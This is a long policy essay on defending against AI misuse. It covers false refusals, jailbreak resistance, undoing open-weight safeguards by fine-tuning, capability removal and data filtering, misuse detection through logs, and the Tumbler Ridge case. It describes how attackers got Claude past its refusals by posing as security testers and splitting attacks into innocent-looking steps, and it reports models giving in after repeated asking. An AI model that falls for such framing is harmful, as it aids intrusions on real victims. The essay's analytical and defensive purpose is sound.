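Computing is now the smaller cost of hardening. The larger one falls on people whose legitimate requests the system refuses.

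Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about one exchange in 2,000. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A million exchanges would then include 10 such attempts and about 500 refusals, so at least 490 of the refusals would affect harmless users. Stopping the 10 real attempts may justify that burden on innocent people.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are affected. If one exchange in 100 concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell there, the system would refuse 5 per cent of those exchanges. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but refusals still fall more heavily on scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.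 A toxicologist may therefore encounter the safeguards every week, far more often than a student writing history essays.

Developers can block requests for help with biological weapons while refusing fairly few legitimate users, because few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions on making a pathogen more dangerous. Blocking hacking requests affects more legitimate users. A company's security team looks for flaws in its own software in much the same way as a criminal does, and often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *GPT-5.6* that a model that can write code for defensive work can do much of the offensive work too. A classifier that reads only the conversation may be unable to tell a security team from a criminal.

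In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, and tightened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a fixed set of hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests do not measure how long an expert would need to find a new attack. OpenAI warned that the extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

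The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, reports that Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. Both statements can be true, because better training can help a model recognise harmless requests in ordinary conversation while the separate checks for hacking still interrupt people who have done nothing wrong.

For security work, OpenAI judges the user as well as the request. When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI invited security professionals to apply for versions with fewer safeguards, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. Approved users avoid some of the friction, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may find it harder to get approval than a bank does.

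### Whether safeguards are getting cheaper to break

The safeguards on the best-protected hosted models have become harder to break, at least for biological weapons. In the UK institute's comparison, the time an expert needed to break them rose about fortyfold within a year or so, while Anthropic cut the computation its classifiers need by more than 95 per cent. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to deck armour. It also weakens the suggestion by Bengio and colleagues that attackers are gaining on defenders.

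The comparison is incomplete because computing is only part of the cost of a defence. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and repair, and the companies have not published what that work cost. Attackers also share what they find, so an attack that took one expert seven hours to develop can be used by hundreds of other people until the provider notices and closes the gap.

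Safeguards against hacking misuse have improved too, but in 2026 experts could still break them within hours. Many legitimate requests resemble harmful ones, so a provider cannot keep blocking more requests without driving away the people who fix software. More spending on filters will probably do less good against hacking than against biological weapons.

The weaker models are still easy to break, and newer ones are not always better. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four domains.

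An attacker who can choose among models only has to break the cheapest one that is capable enough for their purpose. On FAR.AI's figures, that costs $58. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change this cost, but bringing Grok and Gemini up to the level of the other two models would raise it at least 240-fold. If all four models are capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the next dollar spent on hardening should go to the one with the weakest safeguards. But the money belongs to different companies, and Anthropic cannot spend its safety budget on Grok.

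Strong safeguards on the leading model still matter when no other model can do the same job. The UK institute argues that these safeguards keep a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available as soon as it otherwise would, which gives others time to prepare. The delay lasts until a less protected model catches up, and the institute estimated that the best openly available models trail closed ones by four to eight months.

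## Open-weight models, where the developer cannot filter or watch

To publish an open-weight model, a developer puts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on the internet for anyone to copy.

### What a developer gives up

Most defences on hosted models depend on the provider running the model. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers. The developer has no logs of what they ask and no accounts to close. It also cannot take the files back or fix a weakness in copies already downloaded.

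Refusal training is released with the model because it is part of the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of chosen examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods of making models resist such fine-tuning failed within several hundred training steps or fewer.

Many attackers would not need to go to that trouble. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers asked again until it complied, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The nonprofit SaferAI gave another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On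 safety, it didn't*.

Open release also has benefits. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and nobody can change or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights.

When the developer cannot watch how a model is used, a cloud company sometimes can. The largest open-weight models have about three trillion weights. At half a byte each, these take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent machines from a cloud company. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) recommends oversight of cloud services, among other measures. This oversight would not cover a group with its own servers, or anyone using a smaller model.

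### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Capability removal should survive release better than refusals do, because the model's weights contain less knowledge that a user could extract and misuse. The Chinese company Moonshot tried it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and released as an open-weight model on 4 November.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, the model became steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training text and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming exercises.

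The company also tested a version without the removal, which developers rarely do. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the results for two other models.

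| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it reversed only about a sixth of the model's gain since K3. More attempts could make up much of the difference. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solves 81 per cent of tasks in three attempts would solve about 89 per cent in four. In practice, the released model may be unable to solve some tasks however often it tries, and for those the removal worked.

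The most likely reason for the small effect is that breaking software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Moonshot also built on K3, so whatever K3 had already learned about security was presumably still there. The result is therefore good evidence about removing material late in training, but weaker evidence about models that never saw it.

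Moonshot's modest aim, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. By Moonshot's own figures, the untrimmed model would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's, but the released one is not. Trimming therefore kept the top hacking score among freely available models from rising by about five points. It did little to hinder attackers, who can download DeepSeek's model instead.

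Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that few people examine. According to Maier, it says K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot kept to that margin, defenders would have at least three months with a better model before each of its releases.

Governments may not leave the decision to companies. The week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

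### Filtering biology out of training data

O'Brien and colleagues kept dangerous material out of the training data from the start. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on biology questions chosen as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. A program first flagged training documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total. A milder one sent some of them to a classifier, which let harmless ones through. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

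The filtered models did badly on the sensitive questions but as well as before on unrelated ones. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A second technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. None of the defences held when an attacker both retrained the model and gave it documents to read.

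Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the ten thousand steps needed to undo this filter would take about ten hours on one high-end chip and cost about $50. They note that the attacker would also need a suitable set of texts and the skill to use it. Those are probably bigger obstacles than the money.

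Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. They compared models trained without viral proteins to unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filter mattered more in larger models. On predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99 per cent for other proteins. But most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and for some others the filter made almost no difference.

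Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing. The computing needed rose faster than model size, and a model with 650 million parameters took roughly ten times as much to repair as one with 150 million. If the cost rose only in proportion to size, the same repair to a model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would cost between $44,000 and $74,000. This is a very rough extrapolation from one kind of model to another, and the true figure could be higher, because of the faster rise, or lower, because K3 uses only some of its parameters at a time. An organised group could probably afford that, though many people acting alone could not.

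Removal appears to work better for biology than for hacking. Much of the sensitive biology is in documents that a filter can recognise, but a model can also learn hacking skills from ordinary programming. The comparison is loose, because O'Brien and colleagues tested small models with exam questions, while Moonshot had a very large one attack real software. In both fields, removal is more useful against people without expertise than against a group that can retrain a model.

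### How far behind open-weight models are

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models between two and seven months behind the best hosted ones, depending on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models' general ability over time. He counts back from an open-weight model's release to the day a publicly available hosted model first matched its score. The research group Epoch AI compares models on its own index of general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI measured hacking ability specifically, as did Epoch AI's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

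| Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| General (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December 2026 |
| General (Epoch AI) | Average for the best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Best models | 4.4 months |
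| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Any skill that open-weight models first gained with K3.1 Pro had already been available on hosted models for at least 64 days, and possibly much longer if it was only slightly beyond the previous open-weight leader.

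It is not clear whether the gap is closing. In AISI's hacking tests, it was 6–10 months for most of 2025 and 4–7 months by July 2026. Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four. Raschka's figures vary by model: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

These figures may overstate how long defenders have. Goemans and colleagues point out that a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more computation on each problem. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally better Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The low price of open-weight models makes this practical. One long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run the cheaper model 71 times for the same money. However, DeepSeek's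 model got less far in the attack, and running it repeatedly would not necessarily make up for that.

Open-weight models still lag behind the best hosted ones, but that lag no longer protects small firms with poor security. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it access.

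### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag an adaptation buffer, a limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She thinks using this time well is a better strategy than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Her argument depends on the difference between the most advanced models and a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model takes an enormous computing cluster, so a government can find out who is doing it. But misuse requires only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. Once one company has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, so more people can afford it.

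In a recent paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner replies by imagining that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

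Her case against indefinite control is convincing, but the comparison with soil exaggerates how hard control will be over the next few years. Few organisations can train a model with three trillion parameters, and the best open-weight models come from a handful of companies. A government that wanted a delay of several months would have to persuade or compel only those companies. This will change as training becomes cheaper, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* says that small groups and even individuals may eventually be able to produce dangerous models.

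Toner supports short delays, in which new capabilities stay private for months or years before open-weight models catch up, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it by giving defenders an earlier start. She admits that the buffer may still be too short, or the preparations too difficult, to avoid enormous damage. For example, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and defenders would have no warning.

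### Whether a few months is enough

Suppose a water company needs twelve months to replace vulnerable control software, and open-weight models are four months behind. If the company starts as soon as the danger becomes clear, it will still be exposed for eight months. Delaying the release by two months or finishing the work two months sooner would each reduce this to six. The delay would help every water company, including those that had not started, while faster work would help only the company that did it. However, the delay would also keep the model from everyone who would have used it well.

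The buffer also depends on safeguards for hosted models, because developers already sell access to the dangerous capability during those four months. If an attacker can jailbreak the hosted model in an afternoon, the water company has no buffer against that attacker. The same is true if someone steals the weights.

The main difficulty with using Toner's argument to move money out of output hardening is that the time she wants to use to build resilience exists only because developers keep their weights private and their safeguards work reasonably well. A government could spend more on preparation without weakening either, but if a developer cut its safeguards to pay for that preparation, defenders would have less time to complete it.

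Hardening a hosted model against a particular kind of misuse becomes less valuable once an open-weight model can give the same help, because it then protects only against people who cannot or will not use the open-weight model. The sensible time to shift effort away from hardening therefore differs for each capability, depending on what people can already download.

### The spread of anti-ship missiles

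Schulte counted anti-ship missiles in 66 countries by 1994. Navies could not recall those missiles or change how they worked, so they had to prepare their own ships to face them. Hospitals and software companies are in much the same position with open-weight models, so the naval comparison fits these models better than hosted ones. The Houthis hit merchant ships in the Red Sea with old types of missile, and a model several months behind the best may likewise be good enough for an attack on a small company.

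The naval parallel to open-weight models is the spread of missiles, though, not the failure of armour. Suppliers lost control of who had missiles, much as a developer loses control of its weights. Navies responded largely with decoys, jamming and guns, which are meant to stop a missile before it hits. Following that example, the first response to open-weight models would be to protect likely targets better, with recovery for the attacks that get through.

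Open-weight models are also harder to contain than missiles were. A country that fires a missile has to buy or build another, but a copied model can run any number of times. Most of the missiles belonged to governments, which other governments could identify and threaten with retaliation, whereas nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Navies also had much longer to adapt. Schulte made his count 27 years after Egypt sank the Eilat, and the first 15 of those years were not enough to get the crew of HMS Sheffield ready.

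## Detecting misuse through accounts and logs

A company that hosts its own model can record what every customer asks and what the model replies, which it can't do for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. When refusals and filters fail, the company may still be able to use that record to stop the misuse, or at least to warn the intended victims.

### From a flag to a closed account

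OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence on ChatGPT. Software first scans users' conversations and behaviour using classifiers, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads it alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the account's earlier activity. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for closer investigation, in which staff assess the risk against set criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. A user who loses an account can appeal.

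Closing one account achieves little if the user has five others, so the company also looks for accounts that belong to the same person. A shared payment card is good evidence of a link, while a shared internet address is weaker evidence because everyone in a student residence may have the same one.

A single request from an organised group may reveal very little, so OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recommends looking at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. Some users do reveal their methods, though. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running fake social media accounts asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that described their security precautions. A filter would be unlikely to block a request to edit a report, but investigators could use it to learn how the operation worked.

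Finally, the company can use what it has learned to improve its filters, for example by adding the attackers' requests to its classifiers' training data. A company that cut its filters to pay for detection would therefore lose some of the benefit of detection.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

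The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, such as checking whether a stolen password worked. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. But the attackers could not disguise the scale of the whole campaign. At its peak, the group was making several requests per second, far more than anyone could type, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

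By then the attackers had stolen data. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude copied account details from a database and created a hidden user account so the attackers could return. The group also appeared to have passed its access to other teams.

Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the campaign. It closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and shared information with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing a system to detect automated attacks earlier.

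The attack moved much faster than the investigation. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to get from a first scan to a foothold in the network, and another two to six to empty a database. The attackers could have gone from first scan to stolen data in three to ten hours, plus a few minutes for human approval, so Anthropic would have had to notice and act the same day to prevent the theft. For organisations the group had already broken into, the warning probably mattered more than the ban, because closing an account at Anthropic does not remove a hidden account on a victim's network. The victim's staff can remove it once they know to look.

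Good defences, rather than detection, may have saved some of the 25 or so other targets. Claude also hindered the attackers by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing passwords that did not work. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed.

### A Russian influence campaign

In a covert influence campaign, people try to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how the company closed a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia. Their users were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself a community of experts and says it is based in Israel.

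Closing accounts makes it harder for such a group to produce more material, but it does not remove what is already circulating. If a group uses ChatGPT to forge a document and newspapers report it as genuine, OpenAI can ban the forgers, but only editors and officials can correct the claim. Their correction may never reach everyone who saw the original. A ban therefore does more good before a campaign has an audience.

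### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five children, a teacher and herself at a school. Within two weeks, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without telling the police.

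OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Automated systems flag the account. Reviewers close it but decide that the case does not meet the threshold for telling the police |
| After the ban | The user opens a second account, which OpenAI fails to connect to the first |
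| Some months before the letter | OpenAI begins to revise its rules on alerting the police |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting |
| After the shooting | OpenAI contacts the police, finds the second account and tells them about it |
| 26 February 2026 | O’Leary writes that under the revised rules the company would report the first account |

The detection software worked. The failure came afterwards, much as HMS Sheffield received a warning but was lost without firing its decoys. Closing the account also made matters worse in one respect, because the user continued on a second account that OpenAI did not know to check.

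In June 2025 the reviewers had looked for credible and imminent planning and concluded that they had not found it. Under the revised rules, reviewers can refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

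OpenAI seems to have started changing the rules before the shooting. If it had also applied the new rules to accounts it had already banned, it might have reported this one in time. Reviewing old cases after a rule change takes little work compared with monitoring everyone, since reviewers have already read the conversations.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting, but in another case a report led to an arrest. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the local police. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had named a victim, a method and a deadline, so his case would probably have met the old standard as well. The case shows that reporting can work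 when the evidence is clear, but it gives little guidance on the harder cases that the new rules cover.

The victims' lawyers dispute OpenAI's account of the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed that September, which allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team took part or that public relations influenced the decision. If the allegation is true, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, and the remedy would be to let investigators call the police themselves.

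Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police, according to the German broadcaster DW. British Columbia has since sued the company in California, as reported in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable under criminal law, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

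Some of OpenAI's later changes were to its output rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. It will also be able to end a conversation that shows a fixation on violence, and the company may pause an account if this happens several times.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Let r be the share of accounts whose users are planning serious violence, s the share of those accounts that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless accounts that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged accounts that are dangerous is then

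sr / (sr + f(1 − r)).

Suppose a provider checks 10 million accounts in a month, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious violence. Its detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of the dangerous accounts and 99 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 99 dangerous accounts and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

The table shows what happens if the provider reduces the mistakes. It assumes that a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag.

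| Harmless accounts flagged by mistake | False alarms | Dangerous accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Hours of review per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% | 16,700 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% | 1,680 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% | 183 |

A reviewer who spends 120 hours a month reading flagged conversations can get through 720 of them, so the provider would need about 140 reviewers in the first row of the table and two in the last. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. With 300 million accounts and the same rates, the first row would require about 4,200 reviewers and the last about 46. Improving the detector can reduce the workload by far more than hiring could absorb, but the table overstates the benefit. To raise fewer false alarms, a provider usually has to set a higher threshold, and the detector then misses more of the dangerous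 users.

Human review does not remove the problem either. If, in the first row, reviewers wrongly judged 5 per cent of the harmless users to be dangerous, their list would contain 5,000 innocent people and at most 99 real threats. Reporting everyone on the list would send the police to about 50 innocent people for each dangerous one. This is a good reason for a high reporting threshold, even though the Tumbler Ridge case fell below OpenAI's threshold.

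Detection should work better against organised campaigns than against threats of violence. Many harmless people write about violence, including novelists and people who are angry with an employer, and their conversations can look like a real threat. Very few customers have a legitimate reason to attack 30 networks at several requests per second. Security firms do run large tests, but they can usually name a client who will vouch for them.

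OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Its service has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one report per million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many cases the company reviewed and what the police found, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 reports is too many or too few.

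Providers may already have too few people to review flagged messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. If reviewers take a week to reach a flagged message, the provider may learn of an imminent threat only after the attack.

### The cost to privacy

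To find a few dangerous users, a provider has to scan everyone's conversations and let employees read some of them. In the first row of the table, employees read the conversations of about 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous user they find. Many users object. In the online magazine Futurism, Al-Sibai described an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report conversations to the police. Some people may also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, and the provider would then lose both the warning signs and any chance of directing those people to help.

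Governments can also request stored conversations for other purposes. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists 309 government requests in the second half of 2025, including 75 for the content of conversations or other material. OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of those 75. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 requests for the first half of 2026, including 146 for content. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of users, but the total more than doubled from one half-year to the next.

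Companies also use this data for purposes other than detecting misuse. Joseph Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Users who accept monitoring for safety may not expect this.

Deleting logs sooner would reduce these risks, but it would make slow campaigns harder to find. If a provider keeps conversations for only 30 days, its investigators cannot connect a suspicious request today with one from three months ago. The provider could compromise by deleting most conversations quickly and keeping flagged ones longer, but it would then lose the early, innocent-looking requests that might later reveal a pattern.

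### Misuse that providers miss

The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign divided their work into harmless-looking jobs but gave them all to Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used different AI models at different stages of an operation. If a group spread its jobs evenly over five providers, each would see a fifth of the activity, perhaps too little to trigger an alarm. Providers could pool their information, but then a false alarm at one company could lead the others to block an innocent customer.

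Banned users can also return. OpenAI's 2025 threat report describes a Russian operation that came back after an earlier disruption. Banned users can instead switch to an open-weight model, though switching takes time and the new model may be worse.

Most of the evidence about detection comes from the companies that do it. Their reports describe the misuse they caught, and nobody knows how much they missed. The companies also have commercial reasons to publicise their successes. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them. He wants governments to require companies to report violent threats.

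OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027. Counts of flags, reviews and police referrals would help outsiders judge how common false alarms are, especially if the company also said how the referrals turned out. The counts would not show how many dangerous users the software never flagged. Independent auditors would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate that number. Serious misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be very large, and nearly everyone in it would be innocent.

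## Software flaws, where damage can often be repaired

An attack that an AI provider misses still has to work against someone's computers. If it does, their owner can fix the flaw that let the attacker in, rebuild damaged machines from backups and change stolen passwords. If moving effort from blocking to recovery makes sense for any kind of AI misuse, it should make sense for hacking.

### Assuming that intruders get in

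Computer security has already gone through a similar change. In the 1990s, a typical company relied on a firewall, a filter between its network and the internet, and largely trusted anyone inside. An intruder who got past the firewall could reach almost everything. Over the next two decades, security engineers began to plan as if intruders were already inside, an approach they call "assume breach". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), which advises organisations to treat their own networks as no safer than anyone else's.

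NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework*, a widely used planning guide, includes recovery as well as prevention. The first version, in 2014, sorted security work into five functions. A hospital, for example, has to *identify* the computers it depends on, *protect* them from intruders, *detect* break-ins, *respond* by cutting off infected machines, and *recover* by restoring patient records from backups. A 2024 revision added a sixth function, *govern*, which covers who is responsible for this work.

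Prevention did not shrink as detection and recovery grew. "Protect" has five of the revised framework's 22 categories, while "detect" and "recover" have two each. The number of categories is a poor guide to budgets, but companies that assume attackers will get in also build more barriers. A company that no longer trusts its internal network has to check users' identities at every system and divide the network into sections, as bulkheads divide a ship, and it usually keeps its firewall too.

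The same company pays for both the firewall and the backups, so it can move money from one to the other, whereas an AI developer and a hospital have separate budgets.

Detection has become much faster. The median time intruders spend in a network before the victim learns of them fell from 416 days in 2011 to 101 in 2017 and 11 in 2024, according to Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Part of the fall comes from ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and then announce themselves to demand payment. In 2024 the median was five days when the attackers told the victim and 26 when someone else outside the organisation did. The thefts in the espionage campaign of 2025 took only hours, so even detection within 11 days would be too slow to prevent thefts like them.

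### The race after someone finds a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software normally reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers write and test a fix while everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, which is called an embargo. They then release the fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. The release also helps attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one and work out the flaw from the lines that changed.

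AI makes it easier to turn such clues into an attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of research on AI hacking, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of serious known flaws when given their published descriptions, and 7 per cent without them. Current models need much less help than GPT-4 did, but a description presumably still saves them time.

An owner is exposed from the day attackers have a working method until the day the owner installs the fix. Suppose attackers used to need two days to work out an attack from a fix and now need half a day. An owner who takes 30 days to install the fix used to be exposed for 28 days and is now exposed for 29.5. An owner who takes one day used to be safe and is now exposed for half a day. Faster attacks therefore reduce the benefit of installing fixes promptly. They add little to slow owners' exposure time,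 though these owners may still be worse off because more people can now carry out the attack.

### How researchers found the PHP flaws

In October 2026 this race involved a large part of the web. Roughly 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a free programming language. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run their own code on a server without logging in.

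Both flaws were in the way PHP handles memory. In the first, if a request reached the memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request could use.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing another problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, but each would have broken existing software, created new ways to crash a server or required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and has since begun allowing majority decisions.

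The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Less than two weeks later, it showed that the old problem was exploitable, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Calif's researchers had used AI to develop working attacks.
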